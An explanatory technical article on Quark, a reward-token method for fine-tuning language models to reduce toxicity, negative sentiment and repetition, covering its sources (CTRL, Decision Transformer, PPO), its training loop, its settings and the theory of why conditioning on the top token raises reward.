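# Quantized reward tokens and iterative reward-conditioned training of language models

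## What is reward-token training, and what does it build on?

Reward-token training fine-tunes a language model so that its output scores higher on some measure, such as politeness or variety of wording. The model trains on samples of its own writing, each preceded by a special symbol that marks how well the sample scored. After training, a user puts the symbol for the best scores in front of a prompt, and the model tends to write the kind of text that followed that symbol during training.

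The method in this form dates from May 2022, when Lu, Welleck and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington published an algorithm called Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning. They used it on versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, to reduce toxic language, unwanted sentiment and repetition. They called this "unlearning", a term to treat with some care. They presented the work in the main track of NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference.

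Quark addresses the problem of using scores on finished text to improve the model that wrote it. Scoring the text is fairly easy, since a toxicity classifier can read a comment and return a number, but using that number to improve the model is harder. Neural networks learn from gradients, which give, for every parameter, the direction of a small change that would reduce the error. A scorer grades the text only after the model has chosen every word, and each word is a discrete choice, so no gradient runs from the score back to the individual words. A bad score for a twenty-word sentence doesn't identify the word that caused it.

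Lu and colleagues see two problems with the alternative of collecting good text and training on it. Text with exactly the desired property is difficult, perhaps impossible, to collect, and a model may overfit the new text and lose abilities it had before.

Quark instead uses the scores to label its training data. It keeps the original model fixed and trains a copy. The copy writes continuations for a set of prompts, a scorer grades them, and everything goes into a growing data pool. The algorithm sorts the pool by score, cuts it into K equal-sized quantile bins, and puts a reward token in front of each prompt, from r_1 for the lowest bin to r_K, the top token, for the highest. It then fine-tunes the copy on samples from all the bins, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. In the next round, the copy writes with the top token in front of every prompt, which tends to bring better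 samples into the pool, and the cycle repeats.

### Language models, rewards and policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The user's starting text is called the prompt, and the text the model adds is called the continuation.

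Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters to make the texts in a dataset more probable. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and a token with probability 0.05 has a loss of 3.0, so training focuses most on tokens to which the model gave low probability. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a smaller, chosen dataset after the main training has finished. The loss doesn't measure the quality of the text, so training on a dataset that contains insults makes insults more probable.

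In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives rewards, and changes its behaviour to earn more. Its policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. When the agent is a language model, the model is the policy, the prompt x is the situation, and the continuation y is the action. The reward function r(x, y) is any scorer that returns one number for the finished text, and the aim is to raise the average of that number over many prompts and sampled continuations. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, sample an action and make it more probable if the reward was good and less probable if it was bad. The scorer doesn't have to be differentiable, but the gradient estimates are noisy, and many of the techniques in modern reinforcement learning exist to control that noise.

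### KL divergence

A policy that chases a reward without restraint can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. The usual guard is a penalty on KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For the choice of a single next token, Quark's version is

KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) = Σ p₀(v) · log [ p₀(v) / p_θ(v) ]

where p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the trained model, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose, as an invented example, that only three words can follow "The driver was":

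| Next word | Original model | Trained model, mild change | Trained model, strong change |
|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| kind | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| stupid | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

For the mild change, with natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.09, 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.35) = −0.05 and 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.28, which add up to 0.14. The largest term comes from the word that lost most of its probability. Cutting that word's probability further, from 0.05 to 0.01, triples the total. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also isn't symmetric, so swapping the two models changes the result for the mild change to 0.09. The direction of the penalty affects what the trained model can do.

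### Control codes

Lu and colleagues name three earlier works as the basis of Quark. The reward token derives from CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters that Salesforce Research released in September 2019. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained it on 140 gigabytes of text. They began each training sequence with a label, called a control code, to show the text's source, such as Wikipedia, product reviews or a horror-story forum. The model learns p(x | c), the probability of a text x given a code c, by ordinary next-token prediction. The user then chooses a code when generating text. With the prompt "A knife", the model produced a scene with a blade coming through a hole under the Horror code, and a satisfied customer's note about cutting meat under the Reviews code.

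CTRL had around 50 codes, according to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), and one group of them closely resembles reward tokens. Product reviews have star ratings, so Keskar and colleagues could add the rating to the code. The model generated praise for a hair product when given "Rating: 5.0" and a complaint about a flimsy case when given "Rating: 1.0". *Plug and Play Language Models* used high and low ratings to make CTRL generate positive or negative text in order to compare steering methods.

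Customers had written the reviews and given those star ratings, and both stayed fixed throughout training. Quark uses the same mechanism but produces the text and labels itself. It adds K new tokens to the vocabulary, each with its own embedding (the vector of numbers a model uses to represent a token), and training adjusts these embeddings from round to round as new samples arrive.

### Rewards as inputs

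Conditioning on a reward also has a history in reinforcement learning, where methods usually predict rewards and then pick actions with high predictions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) instead proposed giving a network the reward as a command, such as "get so much reward within so much time", and training it to output the action. The training examples are built in hindsight: an agent's actions between any two moments earned some amount of reward in some amount of time, so they are a correct answer to the command to earn exactly that reward in that time. Every pair of start and end times gives an example, so a single trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples by Schmidhuber's estimate.

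Learning from such examples is plain supervised learning. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents the idea as a way to learn from rewards when gradients can't pass from reward back to action, with the reward input set to its maximum at test time. Schmidhuber's agent also adds new experience to its training set as it goes, which makes upside-down reinforcement learning more similar to Quark's loop than the work Quark cites is. The first experiments appeared in a companion paper, *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019). Schmidhuber describes the pilot version as better than traditional algorithms on certain difficult problems.

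Lu and colleagues do cite *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, June 2021), which applied the transformer, the network design behind GPT models, to recorded games and robot simulations. It represents each recording as a sequence of triples, each containing the return-to-go (the sum of rewards still to come), the state of the environment, and the action. The network learns to predict each action from what precedes it. At test time, the user sets the first return-to-go to a high value, and the program subtracts each reward as the agent receives it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this return-conditioned sequence modeling.

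Chen and colleagues showed why this can work with a toy problem, finding the shortest path through a graph, with a reward of −1 for each step spent away from the goal. They trained only on random walks, with no expert examples. When they asked for the highest possible return at each node, the model produced optimal paths, because the random data already contained the pieces of those paths and the returns distinguished them from worse ones.

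With 1% of a standard dataset, the Decision Transformer matched or came close to Conservative Q-Learning on three of four Atari games. Conservative Q-Learning is a strong method that learns a value function (an estimate of future reward). On the fourth game, Qbert, the Decision Transformer scored 15 and Conservative Q-Learning scored 104, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. Another experiment is more relevant to text because it withheld all rewards until the end of the episode, and a toxicity classifier also gives its single score at the end. On a simulated hopping robot with good training data, this change lowered Conservative Q-Learning's score from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's barely changed, from 107.6 to 107.3. The result comes from robot control, so it supports using this approach for language only by analogy.

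Chen and colleagues also tested whether their model was only imitating the best part of its data. On the Atari game Breakout, a model trained only to imitate the top 10% of the data scored 28.5, while the Decision Transformer, trained on all the data, scored 267.5. On the robot tasks, where data was plentiful, the two scored about the same on average (56.7 and 56.1). Training on mediocre examples therefore seems to help most when there are few good ones.

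Quark adopts the Decision Transformer's central idea of placing a desired reward in the input before the action. Quark keeps sampling new text, whereas the Decision Transformer learns from a fixed dataset. Quark also drops the countdown of returns and treats a whole continuation as a single action with a single reward, a set-up called a one-step bandit.

### PPO and the penalty for drifting

The third source is the reinforcement learning that laboratories were already using on language models. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI developed Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO starts from the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. A learned value function, usually a second network or an extra output on the policy network, predicts the expected outcome. PPO estimates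 the advantage by combining rewards and value predictions over several later steps, which spreads a late reward over the actions that led to it.

Repeated updates on one batch of samples can wreck a policy, and PPO guards against this by clipping. Write ρ for an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A for its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

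min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ε is a small number such as 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, the objective offers nothing for raising it further on that batch. In tests by Schulman and colleagues on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the algorithm averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no restraint at all.

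Clipping keeps the policy near its own recent past, and many small steps can still carry it a long way from where it began. For language models that starting point matters, since it holds the grammar and the sense. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore followed earlier work by Jaques and colleagues and subtracted a penalty from the reward. With π for the policy in training and p₀ for the pretrained model, the modified reward is

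R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

The penalty reduces the reward by 2.3β for a continuation that has become ten times as probable as it was under the pretrained model. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence of the policy from the pretrained model. Ziegler and colleagues use it to keep the output varied and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model, trained on human choices between texts, is still reliable. In their style tasks, people judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. After training with 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

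Quark still penalizes divergence from the original model, but it moves the penalty from the reward into the training loss. This lets it compute the divergence over the full vocabulary at each token instead of estimating it from the sampled tokens.

### What Quark left out

Quark drops most of the rest of PPO. It has no value network, which Lu and colleagues consider an advantage because the additional models in such methods often double the number of parameters to train. It doesn't use clipping, because it maximises the likelihood of stored samples without weighting actions by a probability ratio. It also has no multi-step returns, because each text has one score.

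Quark sorts samples by reward instead of using a value network. A reward of 0.7 is hard to interpret without a baseline, and a sample's rank in the data pool provides one by comparing it with everything else the model has written. This comparison is cruder than PPO's, because a value network can predict a lower reward for a nasty prompt than for a harmless one. Quark sorts samples from all prompts together, so a decent reply to a nasty prompt may still land in a low bin.

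Lu and colleagues also list PPO's adaptive KL schedule among the finicky settings that Quark avoids. The schedule changes β during training to hold the divergence at a target. Avoiding it is less of an advantage now, because *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a fixed coefficient and notes that most recent PPO implementations do the same. Clipping and the learned value function have lasted longer, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes PPO with both. Quark has its own settings to tune, and for the toxicity experiments Lu and colleagues searched over the number of bins, the weight of the KL penalty and how often the model generates new samples.

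## How does one round of sampling, binning and training work?

Quark starts with a pretrained language model p₀, a set of training prompts X, a reward function r, a number of bins K and a weight β for the KL penalty. The trained model, p_θ, starts as a copy of p₀, and θ stands for all its trainable parameters. The algorithm runs for N rounds, and each round ends with M training steps.

The letter r has two meanings here. The score of a continuation y for a prompt x is written r(x, y), and the reward token for bin k is written r_k.

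### Filling the pool

The first samples come from the original model, which receives each prompt without any reward token. Equation 1 in the paper defines the starting pool:

D₀ = { (x, y, r(x, y)) | y ~ p₀(· | x), for all x in X }

Each entry in D₀ is a triple of a prompt x, a continuation y and its score. The sign ~ means "sampled from", and p₀(· | x) is the original model's distribution over continuations of x. In the toxicity experiment, X contains 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to make language models produce toxic text. The model generates one continuation for each prompt, so the pool starts with 85,000 samples. The Perspective API, a Google service that rates comments, scores each continuation from 0 (toxic) to 1 (non-toxic).

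Lu and colleagues note that the pool can start with any pairs of prompts and continuations that the reward function can score, such as an existing supervised dataset, instead of the model's own samples. This could help when the original model almost never produces a good sample, since even the top bin would otherwise contain mostly poor ones.

Any method of generating text from the model also works. In the repetition experiment, Lu and colleagues generated half of the samples by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and half by nucleus sampling, which picks at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Greedy decoding produces more repetitive text, so the mixture gave them samples with a wide range of repetition to sort.

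### Sorting the pool into bins

The algorithm sorts the pool from lowest to highest reward and divides it into K equal-sized bins, labeled D¹ to D^K. Every sample in bin D^k gets the reward token r_k. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with three bins and the prompt "Hello,". The continuation "how are you?" goes into the top bin and gets r_3, "you're mean" gets r_2, and a cruder insult gets r_1.

A slightly larger invented example shows the bins changing over time. Suppose the pool has ten samples and K = 5, so each bin holds two:

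| Reward token | Scores in the bin |
|---|---|
| r_1 | 0.05, 0.20 |
| r_2 | 0.35, 0.40 |
| r_3 | 0.55, 0.60 |
| r_4 | 0.72, 0.80 |
| r_5 | 0.91, 0.97 |

Binning depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all ten would leave every sample in the same bin, so a user doesn't have to calibrate the scorer or decide what counts as a good score. But binning discards the distances between scores. The samples at 0.05 and 0.20 get the same token, while those at 0.60 and 0.72 get different tokens despite being closer together.

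Because the ranking mixes all prompts together, some kinds of prompt may never appear with a high token. Suppose the six lowest scores in the example all came from hostile prompts and the four highest from harmless ones. The training data would then contain no hostile prompt with r_4 or r_5 in front of it. To respond well to a hostile prompt with the top token, the model would have to apply what it learned about that token from harmless prompts.

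Ranking the samples within each prompt would avoid this problem, but it requires several samples per prompt, and Equation 1 provides only one. Such a ranking would become possible only in later rounds, when the pool has more samples for each prompt.

Equal-sized bins can give different reward tokens to samples with the same score. If four of the ten samples scored exactly 1, two would get r_4 and two would get r_5. This could easily happen in the repetition experiment, where any continuation that never uses the same pair of tokens twice scores exactly 1. A pass-or-fail reward has only two possible scores, so using more than two bins would add little except noise.

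Lu and colleagues don't give a rule for ties, so the outcome depends on the sorting routine. Python's built-in sort keeps tied items in their original order. If a program uses it to sort from lowest to highest and adds new samples at the end of the list, the newer of two tied samples gets the higher token. They also don't say what to do when the pool doesn't divide evenly by K, but this affects at most K − 1 samples and hardly matters in a pool of many thousands.

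### Training on every bin

Each training step draws a batch of samples from the binned pool and changes θ to increase the objective in Equation 2:

E_{k ~ U(1, K)} E_{(x, y) ~ D^k} [ log p_θ(y | x, r_k) − β · Σ_t KL( p₀(· | y_<t, x) ‖ p_θ(· | y_<t, x, r_k) ) ]

E is an average, and its subscripts show what to average over. U(1, K) is the uniform distribution over the whole numbers from 1 to K, so the program picks each bin with equal probability and then picks a sample from it. Since the bins are equal in size, this is the same as drawing samples at random from the whole pool.

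The first term inside the brackets, log p_θ(y | x, r_k), is the log-probability of the stored continuation given the prompt and the reward token. Raising it is ordinary maximum-likelihood training with one extra token in the input. The model receives the sequence r_k, x, y, and the loss covers only the tokens of y. Because training also uses samples from the low bins, it makes an insult more probable after r_1 and a polite reply more probable after r_5.

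The second term is the KL penalty. The program computes the divergence at each position t in the continuation, from 1 to its length T, and adds up the results. The symbol y_<t stands for the tokens before position t, and the coefficient β sets the weight of the sum relative to the first term.

The invented prompt "The driver was" from the previous section illustrates the sizes of the objective's two terms. Suppose the pool contains the one-word continuation "late" in its top bin, and the trained model, given r_5 and the prompt, has the probabilities in the "mild change" column. It gives "late" a probability of 0.60, so the first term is ln 0.60 = −0.51. The divergence from the original model is 0.14. With β = 0.05, the value used for toxicity, the penalty is 0.007, and the objective for this sample is −0.518.

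In Equation 2, both models receive the prompt and the text so far, but only the trained model also receives the reward token. The original model was never trained on reward tokens, so giving it one would only disturb its predictions. Leaving the token out also gives all K tokens the same reference. The likelihood term trains the model to behave differently after r_1 than after r_5, while the penalty pulls its predictions in both cases back towards the original model's.

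### Sampling with the top token

After a stretch of training, the algorithm collects new samples. Equation 3 describes this exploration step:

D ← D ∪ { (x, y, r(x, y)) | y ~ p_θ(· | x, r_K), for all x in X }

The arrow gives the pool D a new value, and ∪ joins two sets, so the new samples are added to the old ones. Unlike Equation 1, Equation 3 draws samples from the trained model instead of the original one and puts the top token r_K in front of every prompt. The model has learned to associate r_K with its highest-scoring text, so Lu and colleagues describe this as exploring the most promising regions of the distribution.

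In the ten-sample example, suppose exploration adds five samples with scores of 0.85, 0.90, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.99. The pool now has fifteen samples, and the algorithm sorts and cuts all of them again, with three to a bin. New samples are in bold:

| Reward token | Scores before exploration | Scores after exploration |
|---|---|---|
| r_1 | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.35 |
| r_2 | 0.35, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 |
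| r_3 | 0.55, 0.60 | 0.72, 0.80, **0.85** |
| r_4 | 0.72, 0.80 | **0.90**, 0.91, **0.93** |
| r_5 | 0.91, 0.97 | **0.95**, 0.97, **0.99** |

The sample at 0.91 has dropped from the top bin to the fourth because the pool has improved. Its text and score haven't changed. Six of the ten old samples have moved down by one bin, and the other four have kept their tokens. The model learned to write text like the 0.91 sample after r_5 in the first round, and in the second it learns to write the same text after r_4. The token r_5 now stands for scores of 0.95 and above, and the average score in the top bin has risen from 0.94 to 0.97.

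The model generated all five new samples with the top token in front of the prompt, but only two of them went into the top bin. The sample that scored 0.85 went into the third bin. Quark labels each sample by its score, regardless of the token used to generate it, so a sample generated with the top token can become a training example of medium-reward text.

Labels can also move up. If the five new samples had all scored below 0.05, they would have filled most of the bottom two bins, and the old sample at 0.80 would have risen from r_4 to r_5. The top token would then have stood for worse text than before. The binning step doesn't prevent this, so progress depends on exploration finding better samples, which the next section covers.

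Lu and colleagues classify Quark as an online, off-policy algorithm. It is online because it collects new samples during training, and off-policy because it also learns from samples generated by earlier versions of the model. Quark adds new samples to the pool without removing old ones (Equation 3), so after four explorations that each add as many samples as the starting pool held, a fifth of the data still comes from the original model. PPO, an on-policy method, instead collects fresh samples from the current model for its updates.

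At test time, the user samples from the trained model the same way as during exploration, and no longer needs the original model or the data pool.

### The loop as a program

The following pseudocode puts the three equations together:

```
p_theta = copy of p_0, with K new tokens r_1 ... r_K
pool = empty list

for round = 1 to N:

    # sampling
    for each prompt x in X:
        if round == 1:
            y = sample from p_0 given x
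        else:
            y = sample from p_theta given r_K, x
        add (x, y, reward(x, y)) to pool

    # binning
    sort pool by reward
    cut pool into K equal bins; label bin k with r_k

    # training
    for step = 1 to M:
        draw a batch of (x, y, r_k) from all bins
        loss = batch average of
                 - log p_theta(y | r_k, x)
                 + beta * sum over t of
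                     KL( p_0(. | x, y_<t) || p_theta(. | r_k, x, y_<t) )
        change theta to reduce loss
```

The loss is the objective of Equation 2 with its sign reversed, because training software usually minimises. The special case for the first round departs from Algorithm 1, the paper's summary of the loop. Algorithm 1 creates the pool before the loop starts and then samples with r_K in every round, including the first. In a program that followed this literally, the model would generate its first batch of new text after a token it had never been trained on. In their text, Lu and colleagues explain binning and training before exploration, and in that order the model has had some training on the top token before it first uses it.

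Each token embedding in GPT-2 large has 1,280 numbers, so the five reward tokens add only 6,400 parameters to the model's roughly 774 million. Training updates all of the parameters, not just the new embeddings. Lu and colleagues leave training a smaller subset to future work.

GPT-2 predicts the next token at every position in its input. The trained model's input has the additional token r_k at the front, so its prediction for a given token of the continuation is one position later than the original model's. The program has to align the two models' predictions before it computes the divergence, or it will compare predictions for different tokens.

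Lu and colleagues also give the loss as a few lines of code for PyTorch, a neural network library, but the code doesn't quite match Equation 2. It passes the original model's log-probabilities to PyTorch's KL function as the first argument and the trained model's as the second. With the arguments in that order, PyTorch computes KL(p_θ ‖ p₀), the reverse of the divergence in the equation. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the same order in its example, next to a simpler estimate of the reverse divergence, the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's.

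The printed code also differs from the equation in scale. It uses PyTorch's default averaging, which divides the divergence by the vocabulary size as well as by the number of positions. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as in GPT-2, the same β would have about one 50,000th of the weight it has in Equation 2. However, the code is a simplified illustration for another type of language model, and Lu and colleagues used a batched version for GPT-2. The printed code therefore doesn't establish which divergence the experiments penalised, or how strongly, but anyone who copies it should check both the divergence and its scale.

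### Settings and cost

Lu and colleagues used one group of settings for toxicity and sentiment and another for repetition:

| Setting | Toxicity and sentiment | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-2 large | GPT-2 base, already fine-tuned on Wikipedia text |
| Training steps | 8,000 | 60,000 |
| Samples per step (batch size) | 128 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Warm-up steps | 800 | 3,000 |
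| Number of bins, K | 5 | 8 |
| KL coefficient, β | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Exploration frequency | 16 | 8 |
| Computing time | about 100 GPU hours for each task | about 600 GPU hours |

The learning rate controls the size of each change to the parameters, and during the warm-up steps it rises gradually to its full value. All the runs used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the size of the change for each parameter. Lu and colleagues trained on four Quadro RTX 8000 graphics cards. If all four were in use throughout, the toxicity run took about 25 hours and the repetition run a little over six days.

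They chose the toxicity settings by a grid search over 2 to 10 bins, β from 0 to 0.3, and exploration frequencies from 1 to 16. They chose the highest frequency in that range, so the search doesn't show whether exploring more often would have helped. For repetition, they searched over only the number of bins and β.

In the toxicity experiment, exploration frequency is the number of explorations per 8,000 training steps, so a value of 16 means the model generates new samples every 500 steps. The unit is less clear for the repetition experiment, which uses a value of 8. If the unit is the same, the model generates new samples every 1,000 steps, or 60 times over the full run. If 8 is the total number of explorations, the model trains for 7,500 steps between them.

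The toxicity settings imply that the loop generates more text than it trains on. If each of the 16 rounds adds one continuation for each of the 85,000 prompts, as Equations 1 and 3 describe, the pool would grow to 1.36 million samples. Training draws about 1.02 million samples from it, over 8,000 steps of 128 samples each. The 64,000 draws in each round equal three quarters of the pool in the first round and less than 5% of it in the last.

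Older samples also have more chances to be drawn. On the same assumptions, the program draws a first-round sample about 2.5 times on average over the whole run, while a last-round sample has roughly a 5% chance of being drawn. Late samples still affect the bins, because each one is sorted with the rest and can push an older sample down, even if the model never trains on it.

When the reward function is an outside service, its request quota can limit how many samples are scored. On these figures, the toxicity run needs well over a million scores from the Perspective API, and Lu and colleagues thank the API's team for supporting their requests for a larger quota. The repetition reward avoids this limit because a program can count repeated tokens without an outside service.

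Lu and colleagues released code for all three tasks on GitHub. The main branch contains the toxicity experiment, which requires the user's own Perspective API key, and separate branches contain the sentiment and repetition experiments. They also released the trained models for each task, so readers can sample from them without retraining.

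## Why does asking for the top token raise the reward?

During training, the top token appears only in front of text from the highest-scoring bin. Maximum-likelihood training makes a model reproduce the frequencies in its data, so after the top token the model should write that kind of text, in roughly the proportions in which the data pool contains it. Bayes' rule gives the exact form:

p(y | x, r_K) = p(y | x) · P(r_K | x, y) / P(r_K | x)

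Here p(y | x) is the frequency of continuation y among the pool's samples for prompt x. P(r_K | x, y) is the probability that this continuation gets the top token, and P(r_K | x) is the share of the prompt's continuations that get it. In the first round every sample comes from the original model, so p(y | x) is p₀(y | x).

Suppose the scorer always gives the same text the same score. Then P(r_K | x, y) is 1 for text above the top bin's threshold and 0 for text below it. The formula sets the probability of text below the threshold to zero and divides the probability of the rest by a, the share of the prompt's samples that reach the top bin. If a is one fifth, each remaining continuation becomes five times as probable. A model that learned this perfectly would write only the best fifth of what it already writes for that prompt.

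The cut multiplies the probability of every surviving text by 1/a, so the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is log(1/a). For a = 1/5, that is 1.61 nats (using natural logarithms). Quark's penalty uses the divergence in the opposite direction, which is infinite for a perfect cut-off because the new distribution gives zero probability to text that the old one can produce. A model trained with the penalty therefore can't reproduce the cut-off exactly, as the next section explains.

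### How one score changes single words

A language model chooses one token at a time, and the same rule applies to each choice:

p(y_t | x, y_<t, r_K) = p(y_t | x, y_<t) · P(r_K | x, y_≤t) / P(r_K | x, y_<t)

The new factor compares the chance of ending in the top bin after choosing token y_t with the chance before choosing it. In the invented example "The driver was", suppose a fifth of all continuations reach the top bin, but very few of those that begin with "stupid" do:

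| Next word | Probability before training | Chance of reaching the top bin | Probability after the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| kind | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.360 |
| stupid | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

For "late", the calculation is 0.50 · 0.25 / 0.20 = 0.625. Over many samples, "stupid" rarely follows the top token, and the model learns this through next-token prediction. This gives it something like a value estimate for each word without a separate value network.

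*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses this kind of update, which trains a model to imitate the choices that led to successful samples. Russo proves that, when learning is exact, the relative gain in the success rate equals the chi-squared divergence (another measure of distance between distributions) between the new policy and the old one, so a large change in the policy always brings a large relative gain. If success means reaching the top bin, the cut-off raises the success rate from 0.2 to 1, a relative gain of 4, and its chi-squared divergence is also 4.

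### Repeating the cut

One round of sorting and training can at most teach the model to match the best fifth of its own samples, so further progress comes from repeating the loop. The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from Lu and colleagues. It assumes one prompt, rewards spread uniformly from 0 to 1, five bins, batches of equal size, perfect learning and no KL penalty.

The original model's mean reward is 0.50. In the first round, the top bin covers rewards from 0.8 to 1, so the mean under the top token is 0.90. All rewards in the second batch therefore fall between 0.8 and 1.

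If each batch counts as one unit, the pool now holds two units, and its top fifth holds 0.4. Between 0.8 and 1, the first batch has a density of 1 and the second a density of 5, for a total of 6. The top bin is therefore 0.4/6 = 0.067 wide, with a threshold of 0.933 and a mean of 0.967. A third batch, from 0.933 to 1, adds a density of 15 there, for a total of 21. The pool's top fifth now holds 0.6 units, so the top bin is 0.6/21 = 0.029 wide and its mean is 0.986.

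A program could also discard the old samples and cut only the newest batch. The width would then shrink to a fifth in every round:

| Round | Top bin, keeping all samples | Mean reward | Top bin, newest batch only | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best 1 in 5 | 0.900 | best 1 in 5 | 0.900 |
| 2 | best 1 in 15 | 0.967 | best 1 in 25 | 0.980 |
| 3 | best 1 in 35 | 0.986 | best 1 in 125 | 0.996 |
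| 4 | best 1 in 70 | 0.993 | best 1 in 625 | 0.999 |

The shares refer to the original model's text. They hold for any continuous distribution of rewards because binning depends only on rank, but the mean rewards depend on the distribution being uniform.

Keeping old samples makes the loop improve more slowly and stay closer to the original model. After 16 rounds, as in the toxicity experiment, the top token would represent the best 1 in 4,845 of the original model's continuations, at a divergence of 8.5 nats. If old samples were discarded, it would represent the best 1 in 150 billion, at 25.8 nats. No real run could learn such a distribution from about a million samples, so these figures only show how differently the two rules behave.

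### Related ways of selecting samples

The cross-entropy method, an established optimisation technique, follows almost the same steps. It draws a batch of candidates from a probability distribution, keeps the best fraction, refits the distribution to them by maximum likelihood, and repeats. If it keeps the best fifth of each batch, it behaves like the version above that discards old samples. Quark differs because it keeps its old samples and also fits the lower bins, each under its own token.

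Best-of-n selection improves the output without any training by generating n continuations, scoring them and returning the best. If rewards are uniform, the mean reward of the best continuation is n/(n + 1), so best-of-9 matches the mean of 0.90 from Quark's first round. Its divergence from the original distribution is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.31 nats for n = 9, compared with 1.61 nats for the cut-off. But best-of-9 needs nine samples and nine scores for every answer, while the trained model, under the assumptions above, needs one sample and no scorer.

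A softer rule weights every sample by its reward instead of discarding those below a threshold. Russo shows that this is equivalent to treating a reward of 0.7 as a 70% chance of success and then conditioning on success. On uniform rewards, this rule raises the mean from 0.50 to 0.67, while the cut-off raises it to 0.90. The cut-off gains more because it separates good samples from mediocre ones more sharply.

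Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that the softer rule, repeated with exact updates, converges to the best action that the initial policy ever takes. In one-step problems, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best reward grows only with log(1/ε). Suppose the best text has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the original model, and the next best has a reward of 0.8. Their bound guarantees a mean reward within 0.01 of the best after 52 rounds. In the idealised Quark loop, the best text would fill the top bin after ten rounds.

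Their proof doesn't cover thresholds or a growing pool, but its main restriction also applies to Quark, which is that selection can only favour text that the sampler produces. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, but a text with a probability of 1 in a trillion almost certainly won't appear in a pool of a million samples, and nucleus sampling excludes unlikely tokens. Text better than the samples has to come from the model's generalisation, or from outside text added to the pool at the start.

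Russo shows that success conditioning with fresh samples at every training step moves the parameters in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Quark takes 500 steps between explorations in the toxicity experiment, so most of its steps don't follow the current model's policy gradient. But the pool's top bin stays fixed between explorations, so the model can keep moving towards it. This is why Quark can reuse old samples without PPO's probability ratios.

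### Imperfect learning

The trained model only approximates the cut-off, but the loop can still make progress because the top bin's threshold rises whenever more than 1/K of the new samples exceed it. In the previous section's ten-sample example, three of the five new samples did. Suppose K = 5 and the model follows the top token half the time and otherwise writes like the original. In the first exploration, 60% of its samples would exceed the threshold, which is three times the 20% needed.

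The final output needs a more accurate model, and Russo gives a bound on the error. Let Δ be the amount by which the model's loss on successful samples exceeds the lowest possible loss, in nats per continuation. For a given prompt, the model's success rate lies within √(Δ/2) of the ideal. An excess of 0.001 nats per token over twenty tokens makes Δ = 0.02 and allows a shortfall of up to 10 percentage points. In many reinforcement-learning problems, an extra factor makes such bounds worse because small errors lead an agent into situations that its training data didn't cover. Text generation avoids this factor because the next situation is always the text so far plus the chosen token.

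The theory assumes a full distribution of continuations for each prompt, but Quark draws only one per prompt in each round. So the model has to combine evidence from similar prompts to learn what top-scoring text looks like.

Return-conditioned agents are known to do poorly when asked for returns beyond those in their data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance follows the requested return up to about the best return in the dataset and then drops sharply. Quark largely avoids this problem because a user can't request a score higher than any in the pool. The highest possible request is r_K, and with five bins, a fifth of the pool carries that token.

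### Noisy scores

The cut-off argument relies on each text having one fixed score. Human ratings vary, and so do scores from a language model that samples its verdicts, so some texts reach the top bin by luck. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the true quality of the top fifth is on average 0.99 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.40 without noise, which reduces the gain by about 30%.

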